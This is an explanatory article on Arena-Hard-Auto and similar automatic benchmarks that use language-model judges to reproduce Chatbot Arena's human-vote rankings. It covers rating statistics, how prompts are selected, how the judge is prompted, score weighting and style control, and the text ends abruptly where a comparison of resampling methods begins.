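# Arena-Hard-Auto and other automatic benchmarks built to reproduce live arena rankings

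## Live arena rankings and the demand for a cheap substitute

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Its operators compute ratings from the votes and publish a leaderboard, which the leading model developers cite. In 2024, researchers from the same group released Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark designed to reproduce the leaderboard without human voters. It uses 500 fixed prompts drawn from the site's traffic, and a strong language model judges the answers. Testing one model costs about $20. Several other benchmarks have the same aim.

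LMSYS, an academic group centred on UC Berkeley, opened the arena in the spring of 2023. The project later became a company called LMArena, and in January 2026 it announced that it had shortened its name to Arena.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. Visitors who can't decide after the first exchange can continue the conversation until they can. The site names the models only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' account of the site, explains that visitors compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because it is difficult to hold a crowd of strangers to one marking scheme, and choosing between two answers needs none. A keyword filter removes conversations that name a model or its maker, because the vote is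 then no longer blind.

By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. By 21 August 2026 the text leaderboard covered 394 models and used more than 7.9 million votes, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* from the Iranian agency Mehr News. The arena is harder to train for than a fixed test because its prompts keep changing. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, found that roughly 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from every prompt of earlier days.

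A plain win rate would summarise these votes badly, because models meet different opponents and one that happened to face weak rivals would look strong. The arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor one number for its strength and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

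P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When two models have equal strengths, the formula gives each a one-half chance of winning. If A is ahead by 0.576, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.562) = 0.64, so A should win 64 votes in 100. The leaderboard shows strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where the same formula is written 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) and a lead of 0.576 becomes 100 points. The zero of the scale is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between strengths.

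Fitting reverses this calculation by searching for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. With only two models and 64 of 100 votes for A, the fitted lead is ln(64/36), which is about 0.575, or 100 points. With more models, some can be compared indirectly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A's predicted share of the votes against C is 76%, even if voters never compared the two. This prediction rests on an assumption about preferences that fails when they are circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, and the arena weights the votes so that pairs it shows often do not dominate the result.

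Scores at the top of the table are close. For the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, the Chinese technology site ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1501. With a 26-point lead, the first model should win about 54% of its votes against the tenth. To rank the leading models correctly, a substitute has to detect preferences that are close to an even split.

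ITHome labels these scores "ELO", a name left over from the arena's first months. The Elo system, which chess federations use, updates a player's rating after every game by adding K times the difference between the actual and the expected result. The arena's code, as reproduced in the blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), set K to 4, so a win over an equal opponent added 2 points. Recent games therefore count more than old ones. This suits chess players, who improve or decline, but not language models with fixed weights. Shuffling the order of the same votes changed a model's rating.

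In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update on the site's methods, LMSYS announced its move from Elo to Bradley-Terry. It had the full history of votes and could assume that most models stayed the same, so it no longer needed to take the order of the games into account. Both systems use the same formula for the chance of a win, but Bradley-Terry fits it to all games at once. The rankings hardly changed, and the leaderboard column kept the heading "Arena Elo". The assumption that models stay the same can fail because companies can change a hosted model without notice. LMSYS therefore began to rate dated versions separately, and found that GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June version 1152.

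### Confidence intervals and rank correlations

A rating from a limited number of votes is an estimate, and the bootstrap estimates how far off it might be. From the 100 votes above, a computer draws a sample of 100 at random, putting each vote back after drawing it, so some votes turn up more than once and others not at all. It then fits the ratings again. One sample may have 60 votes for A, which gives a lead of 70 points, and the next may have 69, which gives 139. After a few hundred samples, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. For 64 wins in 100 votes, the interval runs from roughly 35 to 173 points. For 6,400 wins in 10,000 votes, it runs from about 93 to 107, so a hundred times as many votes makes the interval about a tenth as wide.

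The arena has since stopped using the bootstrap. Chiang and colleagues chose a formula for the standard error that holds even where the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately true. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that now produces the leaderboards, also computes its confidence intervals directly, partly for speed. Automatic benchmarks still use the bootstrap. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used 100 rounds of resampling for Arena-Hard-Auto in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*.

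Comparing a benchmark's ranking with the arena's calls for a measure of agreement between two orders, and the literature relies on two. Spearman's correlation works on positions. For n models without ties it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two positions. Kendall's correlation works on pairs: it is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number that they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. Both give 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With four models:

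| Arena order | Benchmark order | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D | D, A, B, C | −0.20 | 0.00 |

In the upper row, two models move by one place each, so S is 2 and Spearman's value is 1 − 12/60. Five of the six pairs keep their order, so Kendall's value is (5 − 1)/6. In the lower row, D moves up three places and the others each drop one. S rises to 12, and three of the six pairs are reversed. Because Spearman's measure squares the differences in rank, it penalises one large misplacement heavily and swaps of neighbours lightly, which is why Kendall figures for the same two leaderboards are often lower. Papers tend to print both as percentages, so "90% Spearman" means a correlation of 0.90, not that 90% of the models are in the right place.

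Neither measure accounts for confidence intervals, and both treat a swap between two models 2 points apart the same as a swap between two models 200 points apart. The choice of arena ranking also matters, since the arena publishes many. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, compared the category leaderboards by Kendall's correlation. The leaderboards for coding, mathematics and hard prompts agreed more with one another than with the one for creative writing, although all the correlations were fairly high.

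### Why votes come too slowly

In early 2024 the arena received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day across all models, and the average model had about 8,000. A new model that appeared in every battle would have needed four to eight days to reach that average. Both traffic and the number of models have grown since then. Gemini 4 Argon had 4,892 votes and an interval of ±9 points in the week to 11 October 2026, according to the table in ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Seven weeks later it had 28,856 votes and an interval of ±5 points.

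That pace is tolerable for a public leaderboard but too slow for a developer in the middle of training. Training produces a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive stages) and variants that differ in their data or settings, and the developer has to decide every day which of them to continue with. Li and colleagues call live human evaluation infeasible for such frequent use. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post that introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, describes benchmarks as a cheap proxy that developers use to select models, not as a certificate of final quality.

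Developers can send unreleased models to the arena under an anonymous label. In its September 2025 policy, LMArena promises to keep such a model in the arena until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating, unless the developer withdraws it. But a thousand votes do little to separate closely matched models. On the October 2026 coding leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol had 911 votes and an interval of ±20 points, and two checkpoints from the same training run may well differ by less than that. Anonymous testing is therefore practical for a few finished candidates, but hardly for daily comparisons.

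Multiple-choice tests were already cheap and quick, but they miss much of what voters respond to. LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant, scored 47.0 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Alpaca-13B, the same model after training to follow instructions, scored 48.1, though people who chat with both notice a far bigger difference.

### A model in place of the voters

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using a strong language model as the judge in place of the voters. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 handwritten questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 marks every answer out of ten, and a model's score is the average of its 160 marks. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 and Alpaca-13B 4.53, a clear difference that had not shown up in their MMLU scores.

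The team also tested whether GPT-4 judges as people do. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models, and collected about 3,000 votes. On first-turn answers where both sides expressed a clear preference, GPT-4 agreed with the human voter in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%. This result made the method respectable, but the figures fall to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random voting, when ties are included and GPT-4's verdict is counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers. Agreement was about 70% when the two models were close in strength and approached 100% when one was far ahead, so GPT-4 was least reliable on the comparisons developers most need. Random errors of that kind average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias towards one sort of answer does not.

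LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added a column of MT-Bench scores beside the arena ratings. Within a year, the top models' scores were too close together for MT-Bench to be of much use in ranking them. In the original tests, GPT-3.5 had scored 7.94 out of 10 and GPT-4 had scored 8.99, which left about one point for any stronger model. Li and colleagues measured the effect on 20 leading models from the arena of April 2024, using separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the 190 pairs (about 43), while the arena's own votes separated 85.8% (about 163).

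MT-Bench's Spearman correlation with the arena was still 89.9% (Kendall's was 64.2%). The benchmark got the broad order right but could not confidently separate the models in more than three quarters of the pairs. The comparison comes from a team with a rival benchmark, but the result is hardly surprising given how little room was left on the scale.

Harder questions were the obvious remedy, and the arena's users had already submitted many of them. An automatic pipeline called BenchBuilder picked Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts from those submissions. In May 2024 the arena also opened a Hard Prompts category. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) defines it as the prompts that meet at least six of seven criteria, which include specificity and domain knowledge. A language model labeled about a million prompts, and about 20% of them qualified. Visitors'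 votes still rank the models in this category, so it provides a human ranking on much the same kind of prompt that Arena-Hard-Auto uses.

An automatic benchmark of this type has five parts:

- a fixed set of prompts, hard enough for strong models to give answers of different quality;
- a judge, the language model that decides which of two answers is better;
- a baseline model, one fixed opponent for all the others, which spares the benchmark from having to play every model against every other;
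- a scoring rule that turns the judge's verdicts into a score with a confidence interval, in some versions after an allowance for length and formatting (style control);
- a check of the resulting ranking against the arena's human votes.

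## How hard prompts are selected from arena traffic

BenchBuilder, the pipeline behind Arena-Hard-Auto, selects 500 prompts from 200,000 arena prompts without requiring anyone to read them. Clustering software groups the prompts by topic, and a language model picks out those demanding enough to keep. Li and colleagues automated the work because choosing prompts by hand is slow and expensive, and because a pipeline can be rerun on new traffic when the old prompts are no longer useful.

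Arena traffic has to be filtered because it includes greetings and simple questions that any good model handles well. Comparing two models' replies to "hello" gives almost no evidence of which is stronger, and a 500-prompt benchmark has little room for such cases.

### From 200,000 prompts to 4,000 topics

The pipeline first discards duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. Without de-duplication, one popular question could take several places in the benchmark. Duplicates are also a problem for the live leaderboard. In the May 2024 post announcing the arena's Hard Prompts category, Li and colleagues also released a de-duplication script and tagged repeated prompts in the published votes.

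The other two filters remove non-English prompts and longer conversations, both of which are part of real arena traffic. LMSYS accounted for the missing languages by comparing the benchmark with the arena's English-only ranking, but it did not adjust for the missing longer conversations.

BERTopic, a software package for finding topics in large collections of text, then sorts the remaining prompts. It works in four steps:

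- OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings receive similar lists.
- UMAP shortens these lists while trying to keep close neighbours close, because clustering works poorly on very long ones.
- HDBSCAN looks for regions where many prompts lie near one another and treats each region as a cluster. Nobody has to fix the number of clusters in advance, and a prompt far from any crowd can stay outside all of them.
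- GPT-4-Turbo summarises each cluster in a short name.

The result is about 4,000 topics, with at most 50 prompts each on average.

The sorting is imperfect. LMArena's *Arena Explorer*, which describes a later tool that applies the same techniques to arena traffic, reports that some prompts end up in unsuitable clusters. The outcome depends on the embedding model, on settings such as the minimum cluster size, and on how the software handles outliers. In the published prompt set, *arena hard auto v0.1*, the cluster "ABC Sequence Puzzles & Groups" pairs a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in letters, with a C++ puzzle about three cards marked a, b and c. The two prompts share little apart from those letters. Another cluster, "Historical and Modern Housebuilding", contains a question about the stages of building a house and a request for help with feedback on a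 fellow student's summary.

Such mistakes do limited harm because the clusters serve mainly to spread the selection over many subjects. Misplacing a prompt makes the spread slightly less even but does not make the prompt easier.

### Seven criteria and a cut-off at six

GPT-4-Turbo next reads each prompt and decides which of seven criteria it meets.

| Criterion | What the annotator looks for |
|---|---|
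| Specificity | a request for a particular output |
| Domain knowledge | one or more subjects that the answer must draw on |
| Complexity | several components, variables or levels of reasoning |
| Problem-solving | a problem that the model must actively work through |
| Creativity | some need for an inventive approach |
| Technical accuracy | an answer that has to be technically correct |
| Real-world application | a connection to practical use |

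The quality score is the number of criteria a prompt meets, from 0 to 7. In Li and colleagues' examples, a bare greeting is at the bottom of the scale, and a programming task with OpenCV, an image-processing library, meets all seven criteria. BenchBuilder removes every prompt that scores under 6, the same cut-off as in the arena's Hard Prompts category.

The pipeline also averages the prompt scores in each cluster and removes clusters that average under 5. In LMSYS's examples, clusters on game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while one named "Design Styles and Influences" scored low because its questions were trivial or ambiguous. Removing whole clusters presumably helps exclude prompts that the annotator overrated in an otherwise weak group.

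A prompt that scores 6 can miss only one criterion, so the cut-off works almost like a checklist. A request for a fourteen-line love poem is specific and calls for creativity, and a generous annotator might also credit it with complexity, knowledge of poetry and a practical use, for a score of 5. It cannot reach 6, however hard it is to write a good poem, because it requires neither technical accuracy nor problem-solving. A request to repair a database query can pass even if it requires no creativity.

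Published accounts of the thresholds differ. The rule above, with a minimum of 6 for prompts and 5 for clusters, comes from the paper by Li and colleagues. LMSYS's earlier post gives only a cluster threshold, an average of at least 6, and names both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo as annotators. According to the code's documentation, *BenchBuilder*, GPT-3.5-Turbo makes a cheap first pass that drops prompts scoring under 5 and clusters averaging under 3. GPT-4-Turbo then scores the remaining prompts, and the pipeline keeps those that reach 6.

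The discrepancy matters to anyone rebuilding the set, because a cluster can average 6 and still contain prompts that score 4 or 5. A few of these could have entered the benchmark under the post's rule, but the paper's rule excludes them.

BenchBuilder draws two prompts at random from each of 250 remaining clusters. A topic counts the same whether thirty visitors raised it or a thousand, so the benchmark does not reproduce the arena's mix of subjects, even among hard prompts. Software can still take up a large part of the set because the clustering divides software into many narrow topics.

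Annotating 200,000 prompts costs about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo, or about $45 with Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The developers pay for annotation once for each new set of prompts, whereas judging costs $20 every time someone tests a model.

Li and colleagues also checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts against the majority view of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they treated as correct. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the majority in 85.6% of cases. That figure appears to refer to single criteria. If so, GPT-4-Turbo differed from the majority on about one of the seven labels per prompt, which is enough to move a prompt across the cut-off.

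The check also compares language models only with other language models, one of them from the annotator's developer. It shows that several models apply the criteria in much the same way. It includes no human labels, so it can't show whether a programmer or a teacher would consider the same prompts demanding.

### The first 500 prompts

LMSYS describes most of the v0.1 prompts as well-defined technical problems. The cluster "Concurrency, Sockets, and Webhooks" includes a question about a blocking read interrupted by a signal and a request for C++ code that reads network packets from port 888. In "SQL Client Period Due Dates", one user wants to convert a table of daily account balances into a table of periods. Two questions are about Obsidian, a note-taking program.

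A working programmer would regard several of these "hard" prompts as routine, and the request for packet-reading code is a single sentence. Prompts range from 29 to 9,140 characters and average 406, according to *arena hard*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, which includes the benchmark. The annotator evidently does not require length. It also seems to apply the "complexity" criterion loosely, since a one-line request for a folk tune passed even though a prompt can miss no more than one criterion.

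Unlike the multiple-choice and competition questions in other benchmarks, the prompts have no answer key. LMSYS notes that most of them call for expert judgement, and that paying experts to assess the answers would cost too much. Selecting harder prompts therefore helps distinguish strong models, but it also makes the judge's verdicts harder for an ordinary person to check.

### Evidence that selection matters

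If the quality score identifies useful prompts, a strong model should beat a weaker one more often as the score rises. LMSYS tested this by drawing 50 prompts at each score and having GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-70b. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score. The same trend appeared in comparisons of Claude Sonnet with the smaller Claude Haiku, and of Mistral Large with the weaker Mixtral.

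With only fifty prompts, the 95% margin of error near an even split is ±14 percentage points, so the overall trend means more than the difference between two neighbouring scores. The result may also be circular, because GPT-4-Turbo was both annotator and judge and comes from the same family as GPT-4. It might have favoured GPT-4 most on the kind of prompt it rated highly. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the Claude and Mistral pairs include no OpenAI model.

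A larger gap between models makes a small benchmark far more informative. Suppose the better of two models wins 53% of comparisons on random prompts and 64% on selected ones. Distinguishing 53% from an even split with 95% confidence takes about 1,070 prompts, while 64% takes only about 50. A benchmark of 500 prompts has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so it would miss the first difference and easily detect the second.

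Li and colleagues tested the selection directly by comparing Arena-Hard-Auto with two random sets of 500 arena prompts, run in the same way. Arena-Hard-Auto's Spearman correlation with the arena's ranking was 94.7%, against 64.7% and 72.5% for the random sets. In a ranking of 20 models, a correlation of 94.7% corresponds to a typical error of about two places per model, and the two lower correlations correspond to errors of between four and five places. The random sets differ by almost 8 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on the draw, though two sets are not many. The better random set is still 22 points below Arena-Hard-Auto.

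A random sample of the arena's traffic predicts the arena's ranking worse than a sample of hard prompts that leaves out most of that traffic, partly because of sample size. The arena collects thousands of votes per model, enough for slight preferences on easy prompts to add up, but 500 prompts are too few for that. The judge and the voters may also disagree more on easy prompts, where both answers are correct and the choice comes down to tone or taste. More random prompts would fix the first problem but not the second, and the correlations alone do not show how much each contributes.

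Arena prompts might also be unusual, because visitors know they are testing models and may choose their questions accordingly. Li and colleagues therefore applied BenchBuilder to WildChat-1M, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free public service. The resulting benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto, reproduced the arena's ranking better than random WildChat prompts did. The method apparently does not need arena prompts to predict the arena's ranking.

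The team then replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-3-70B as the annotator and found a similar improvement over random prompts. This is the best available answer to a worry LMSYS raised in its first post, that the models selecting the prompts might bias the selection. The benefit does not depend on using one company's model, but testing a second language model cannot rule out a bias toward certain kinds of question that language models share.

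### The v2.0 prompts

In 2025 the developers released v2.0, with 500 new hard prompts and 250 new creative writing requests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate newly trained models, describes the hard prompts as challenging queries from real users, including open-ended software engineering problems and mathematics questions.

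The developers do not appear to have published a step-by-step account of how they chose the v2.0 prompts, as they did for v0.1. The old cut-off would have excluded most requests for stories and poems, so they must have chosen the creative prompts by some other rule. The comparisons with random prompts concern v0.1, and no equivalent test seems to exist for v2.0. It is reasonable to assume that v2.0 owes its quality to the same kind of selection, but this has not been tested.

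In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) counted 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts in the hard part. These make up all 500 prompts, so none are labelled as law, medicine, business or construction. The labels may cover some variety, since a question about running a server could count as coding. Even so, the hard part looks narrower than v0.1, which included prompts on folk tunes and construction trades.

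A few of the new prompts have checkable answers. Yorke mentions a trigonometric equation and a competitive-programming problem that includes three worked examples, so anyone can run the submitted code against them. For most of the others, the only assessment is the judge's opinion.

Yorke counts 253 coding prompts, 247 mathematics prompts and 250 creative writing prompts in v2.0. Technical prompts therefore outnumber creative ones two to one, although *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) calls the benchmark evenly split between technical prompts (mathematics and coding) and creative writing.

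LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* analyses 2025 traffic in which mathematics accounts for 6.94% of prompts and creative writing for 11.65%. Mathematics has about seven times that share in the hard part of Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0, and creative writing has about three times its traffic share in the benchmark as a whole.

### What technical prompts gain and what they leave out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven criteria may not capture everything that makes a prompt good and may favour technical subjects. The cut-off seems to build in this bias, because it excludes any prompt that involves neither technical accuracy nor problem-solving, and those two criteria fit programming and mathematics far better than advice, explanation or conversation.

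The tilt toward technical prompts helps the benchmark separate models, because a judge can point to specific mistakes in technical answers. A small mistake in code or in a calculation can ruin the whole answer. When LMSYS compared judges, it found that GPT-4-Turbo identified such errors and marked the answers down heavily. An answer about how to console a friend rarely contains such a clear mistake.

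How much the tilt toward technical prompts reduces accuracy depends on whether models that are good at technical work are also good at everything else. The arena's category rankings suggest that they mostly are, with creative writing as a partial exception. But a high overall correlation can hide serious errors about particular models. If a benchmark of 20 models places one that excels at creative writing six places too low, moves the six models below it up by one place each, and ranks the rest correctly, its Spearman correlation with the arena is still 96.8%.

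Hard prompts appear to have become a larger share of arena traffic. They made up about 20% of the prompts the operators labelled in 2024, and 37.33% in LMArena's later analysis. The increase is approximate because the two counts use different samples, and the later one takes only a single vote from some sessions. If it is real, a set of hard prompts now represents more of what visitors ask than it did when Li and colleagues designed the method, though still less than half.

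The creative-writing part of v2.0 is a partial remedy, and it also tests whether only technical prompts can separate models. The leaderboard in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* suggests that creative-writing prompts can too. On creative writing, OpenAI's o3 ranks first with 92.4%, and Athene-V2-Chat, an open-weight model, ranks 25th with 24.2%. The confidence intervals near the top and bottom extend one to three points on either side. Athene-V2-Chat's interval is wider on creative writing (about 2 points on either side) than on the hard prompts (1.2 points), but having half as many prompts would by itself produce much of that difference.

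So a judge can also separate models widely on stories and poems. It is harder to establish whether its ranking matches the one human readers would choose, because a judge with consistent but unusual preferences would also produce narrow confidence intervals.

A developer who reads the two v2.0 scores separately can notice a model that reasons well but writes badly. However, v2.0 has no part devoted to instruction following, a category for prompts with explicit requirements that the answer must meet, which accounts for 21.01% of prompts in the analysis of 2025 traffic. It also has no part for simple factual questions or everyday advice. Translated versions cover the same subjects in other languages.

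## How the judge compares answers and how verdicts become a score

A model tested on Arena-Hard-Auto first answers the fixed prompts. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the README for the benchmark's code, limits the model to one answer per prompt and 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per answer. A judge then compares each answer with the baseline model's answer to the same prompt, once in each order, and a formula turns the 1,000 verdicts into a percentage. The software keeps finished answers and verdicts, so adding a model to the leaderboard requires only generating and judging that model's answers.

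### A single judgment

The judge receives the user's prompt and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. Like an arena voter, it isn't told which models wrote them. Li and colleagues instruct it to write its own answer first, then compare both answers with its own and correct any mistakes it finds. Next it considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant, concise and, if the prompt calls for it, creative. It then looks for important information missing from the answers before choosing one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better.

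Li and colleagues print one complete judgment, on the request for a folk tune in ABC notation. The judge first wrote its own tune in D major, with three beats to the bar. It then rated GPT-4's tune "slightly better" than GPT-3.5-Turbo's because GPT-4's had a more traditional structure, and it reported no significant mistakes in either answer.

Both answers contain the same basic mistake. Each declares four beats to the bar, but GPT-4's bars have two beats and GPT-3.5-Turbo's have three. The judge missed both errors, even though its own tune fits its time signature. Catching them might not have changed the verdict, since both answers share the fault, and one example can't establish an error rate. But it shows that a detailed, confident explanation is weak evidence that the judge has checked an answer.

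### What the instructions are meant to prevent

Writing an answer first is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model sets out its reasoning before it reaches a conclusion. Li and colleagues adopted it to make the verdicts more consistent. It should also make the judge harder to mislead, because a judge that has worked through the problem itself may notice when two confident answers reach the same wrong result. This depends on the judge's ability, since a judge whose own answer is wrong can mark down a correct one. Comparing answers with its own may also lead the judge to favour those that resemble it.

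The instructions define three of the criteria:

- A helpful answer responds correctly or does what the user asked. If the prompt is ambiguous, the judge should prefer a request for clarification to an answer based on a guess.
- A relevant answer has no parts that stray from the question.
- A concise answer is clear and not wordy. This is meant to stop models from winning by padding, since judges of this kind tend to favour long answers.

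The judge is instructed to look for missing information and to favor concision. These criteria conflict because the easiest way to leave nothing out is to write more. The instructions don't assign weights, so the balance between them varies by judge. Including concision as a criterion evidently did not eliminate the preference for longer answers, since the developers later added a statistical correction.

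The five fixed labels let software read the verdict without interpreting the explanation. In Yorke's runs with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 16,996 of 17,000 calls returned a readable verdict. The labels also record how strong a preference is, which the arena's votes do not. But the judge has no equivalent of the voters' "both are bad" option, so two useless answers count as a tie.

### The same pair in reverse order

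Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the software submits every pair in two separate calls, with the order of the answers swapped in the second. If the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, the tested model gets one slight win and one slight loss, which cancel out.

In their MT-Bench experiments, Zheng and colleagues treated such a contradiction as a tie. Arena-Hard-Auto keeps both verdicts, which has the same effect when they are equally strong. When one is stronger, it outweighs the other, so a model judged "significantly better" in one order and "slightly worse" in the other has a net gain.

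Swapping the order of the answers probably affects the scores more than the ranking. If the baseline's answer always came first, every model would face roughly the same disadvantage, so their scores would all fall but their ranking would mostly stay the same. Li and colleagues used this cheaper setup, with one verdict per prompt, when they compared the benchmark with random sets of arena prompts. Its Spearman correlation with the arena was 94.7%, against 93.2% in their main test with both orders. Separability was lower, at 80.5% instead of 87.4%, or about 153 of the 190 model pairs instead of 166. The second verdict seems to have narrowed the confidence intervals without improving the ranking.

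### Three wins for a strong preference

Yorke gives the scoring rule: a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a win. Losses follow the same scale. Suppose a model receives these 1,000 verdicts:

| Verdict | Number | Wins credited | Losses credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong win | 120 | 360 | 0 |
| Slight win | 330 | 330 | 0 |
| Tie | 100 | 50 | 50 |
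| Slight loss | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Strong loss | 150 | 0 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 800 |

The score is 740/1,540, or 48.1%. Without the weights, the model's 450 wins, 450 losses and 100 ties would give a score of exactly 50%. The model falls below the baseline only because it has more strong losses than strong wins.

Li and colleagues argue that the scale distinguishes models better because it penalises large losses more heavily. This is plausible for technical prompts, where a single mistake can ruin an answer. The scale also gets more information out of a small set of prompts. But the arena's data provide no basis for setting the factor at three, because voters do not record how strongly they prefer an answer.

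Other scales are equally defensible. For her main analysis, Yorke spaced the five labels evenly, from 0 for a strong loss through 50 for a tie to 100 for a strong win. The model in the table would score 49.3 on that scale. She reached the same conclusions about judge setups with either scale.

The choice of weighting can still affect close placings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a dataset of the v0.1 verdicts on 72 models, uses a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth, the steps that averaging two evenly spaced verdicts produces. On LMArena's leaderboard of 14 November 2024, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was third with 85.2, just ahead of Athene-V2-Chat (85.0) and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (84.9). In the Stanford data it is fifth, with 0.714 against 0.716 and 0.715 for the other two. GPT-4-Turbo and Yi-Lightning, sixth and seventh on the leaderboard, also change places.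 All these swaps are between models with overlapping confidence intervals, so the weighting seems not to change the broad order.

### From win rate to Bradley-Terry strength

Li and colleagues compute the final scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as the live arena does. But Arena-Hard-Auto compares each model only with the baseline, so the fit just divides a model's wins by its losses.

Set the baseline's strength to 0 and call the tested model's strength b. Its chance of beating the baseline is then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b)). With W weighted wins and L weighted losses, the fit looks for the b that maximises

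W ln p + L ln(1 − p)

The maximum is at p = W / (W + L), the weighted win rate, so b = ln(W/L). For the model in the table, b is ln(740/800), or −0.078, which places the model about 14 points below the baseline on the arena's chess-style scale. Converting b back into a win probability gives 48.1% again.

This calculation uses only the model's own verdicts. Since ln(W/L) rises with the win rate, ranking models by strength gives the same order as ranking them by weighted win rate. This holds for a fit without regularisation, a penalty that pulls all strengths towards zero. The penalty has less effect on a model with many strong verdicts, because those verdicts give the model a larger total weight, so a regularised fit could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal win rates.

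### What changes with style control

The equivalence ends once the fit includes style. LMSYS (2024) introduced style control on the arena by treating differences in style much like additional competitors, each with a strength of its own. Arena-Hard-Auto adopted the method. If the answers come from models with strengths a and b, the chance that the first beats the second becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g·z)))

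Here z measures how much the two answers differ in style, and g measures how much that difference sways the judge. The full version has four such terms, for answer length and for the density of headers, bold text and lists. The length term starts from the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, which Li and colleagues chose because it captures proportional differences. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

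All models share the same g. Suppose two models each win 60% against the baseline. The first writes answers as long as the baseline's, and the second always writes answers twice that length, so its z is 1/3. If g is 1 (a value picked for easy arithmetic), the first model keeps its strength of ln(60/40), or 0.405. The second model's strength drops to 0.405 − 0.333 = 0.072, which corresponds to a score of 51.8%, about 8 points below the first model's.

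The effect on LMArena's November 2024 leaderboard was similar in size. OpenAI's o1-mini, whose answers averaged 1,399 tokens against the baseline's 423, fell from 92.0 to 79.3 and from first place to fourth. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers averaged 691 tokens, rose from 85.2 to 86.4 and took first place.

Because the fit estimates g from the verdicts on all models at once, a model's score also depends on which other models are in the data. To check her setup, Yorke scored GPT-4.1 mini using the benchmark's own method, fitting the verdicts on it together with the published judgments of 27 other models. She obtained 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%. A developer who fits style terms to the verdicts on a single model may get quite a different g, and therefore a score that is not comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

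### How to read an interval

The v0.1 leaderboard lists Claude 3 Opus with a score of 60.4, a 95% interval of (−2.5, 2.5) and an average answer length of 541 tokens. The interval is given relative to the score, so it runs from 57.9 to 62.9. Because of the weighting, the score is not the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred Claude's answer.

Gemma-2-27B, one place lower, scores 57.5, with an interval from 55.4 to 59.9. The two intervals overlap, so the benchmark does not separate the models. Llama-3.1-405B has an interval from 66.9 to 71.5 and is clearly ahead of both. The baseline, GPT-4-0314, always scores 50.0 with an interval of zero width, because its score is fixed by definition.

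Li and colleagues computed these intervals with 100 rounds of the bootstrap. With so few rounds, only the two or three most extreme results on each side determine where a 95% interval ends, so repeating the calculation on the same verdicts shifts the limits. A sample output in LMArena's same README lists Claude 3 Opus with the same 60.4 but an interval of (−2.6, 2.1). More rounds would steady the limits with little extra computation, since resampling requires no new judging.

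What counts as one observation matters more. For the model in the table above, three ways of resampling give very different margins:

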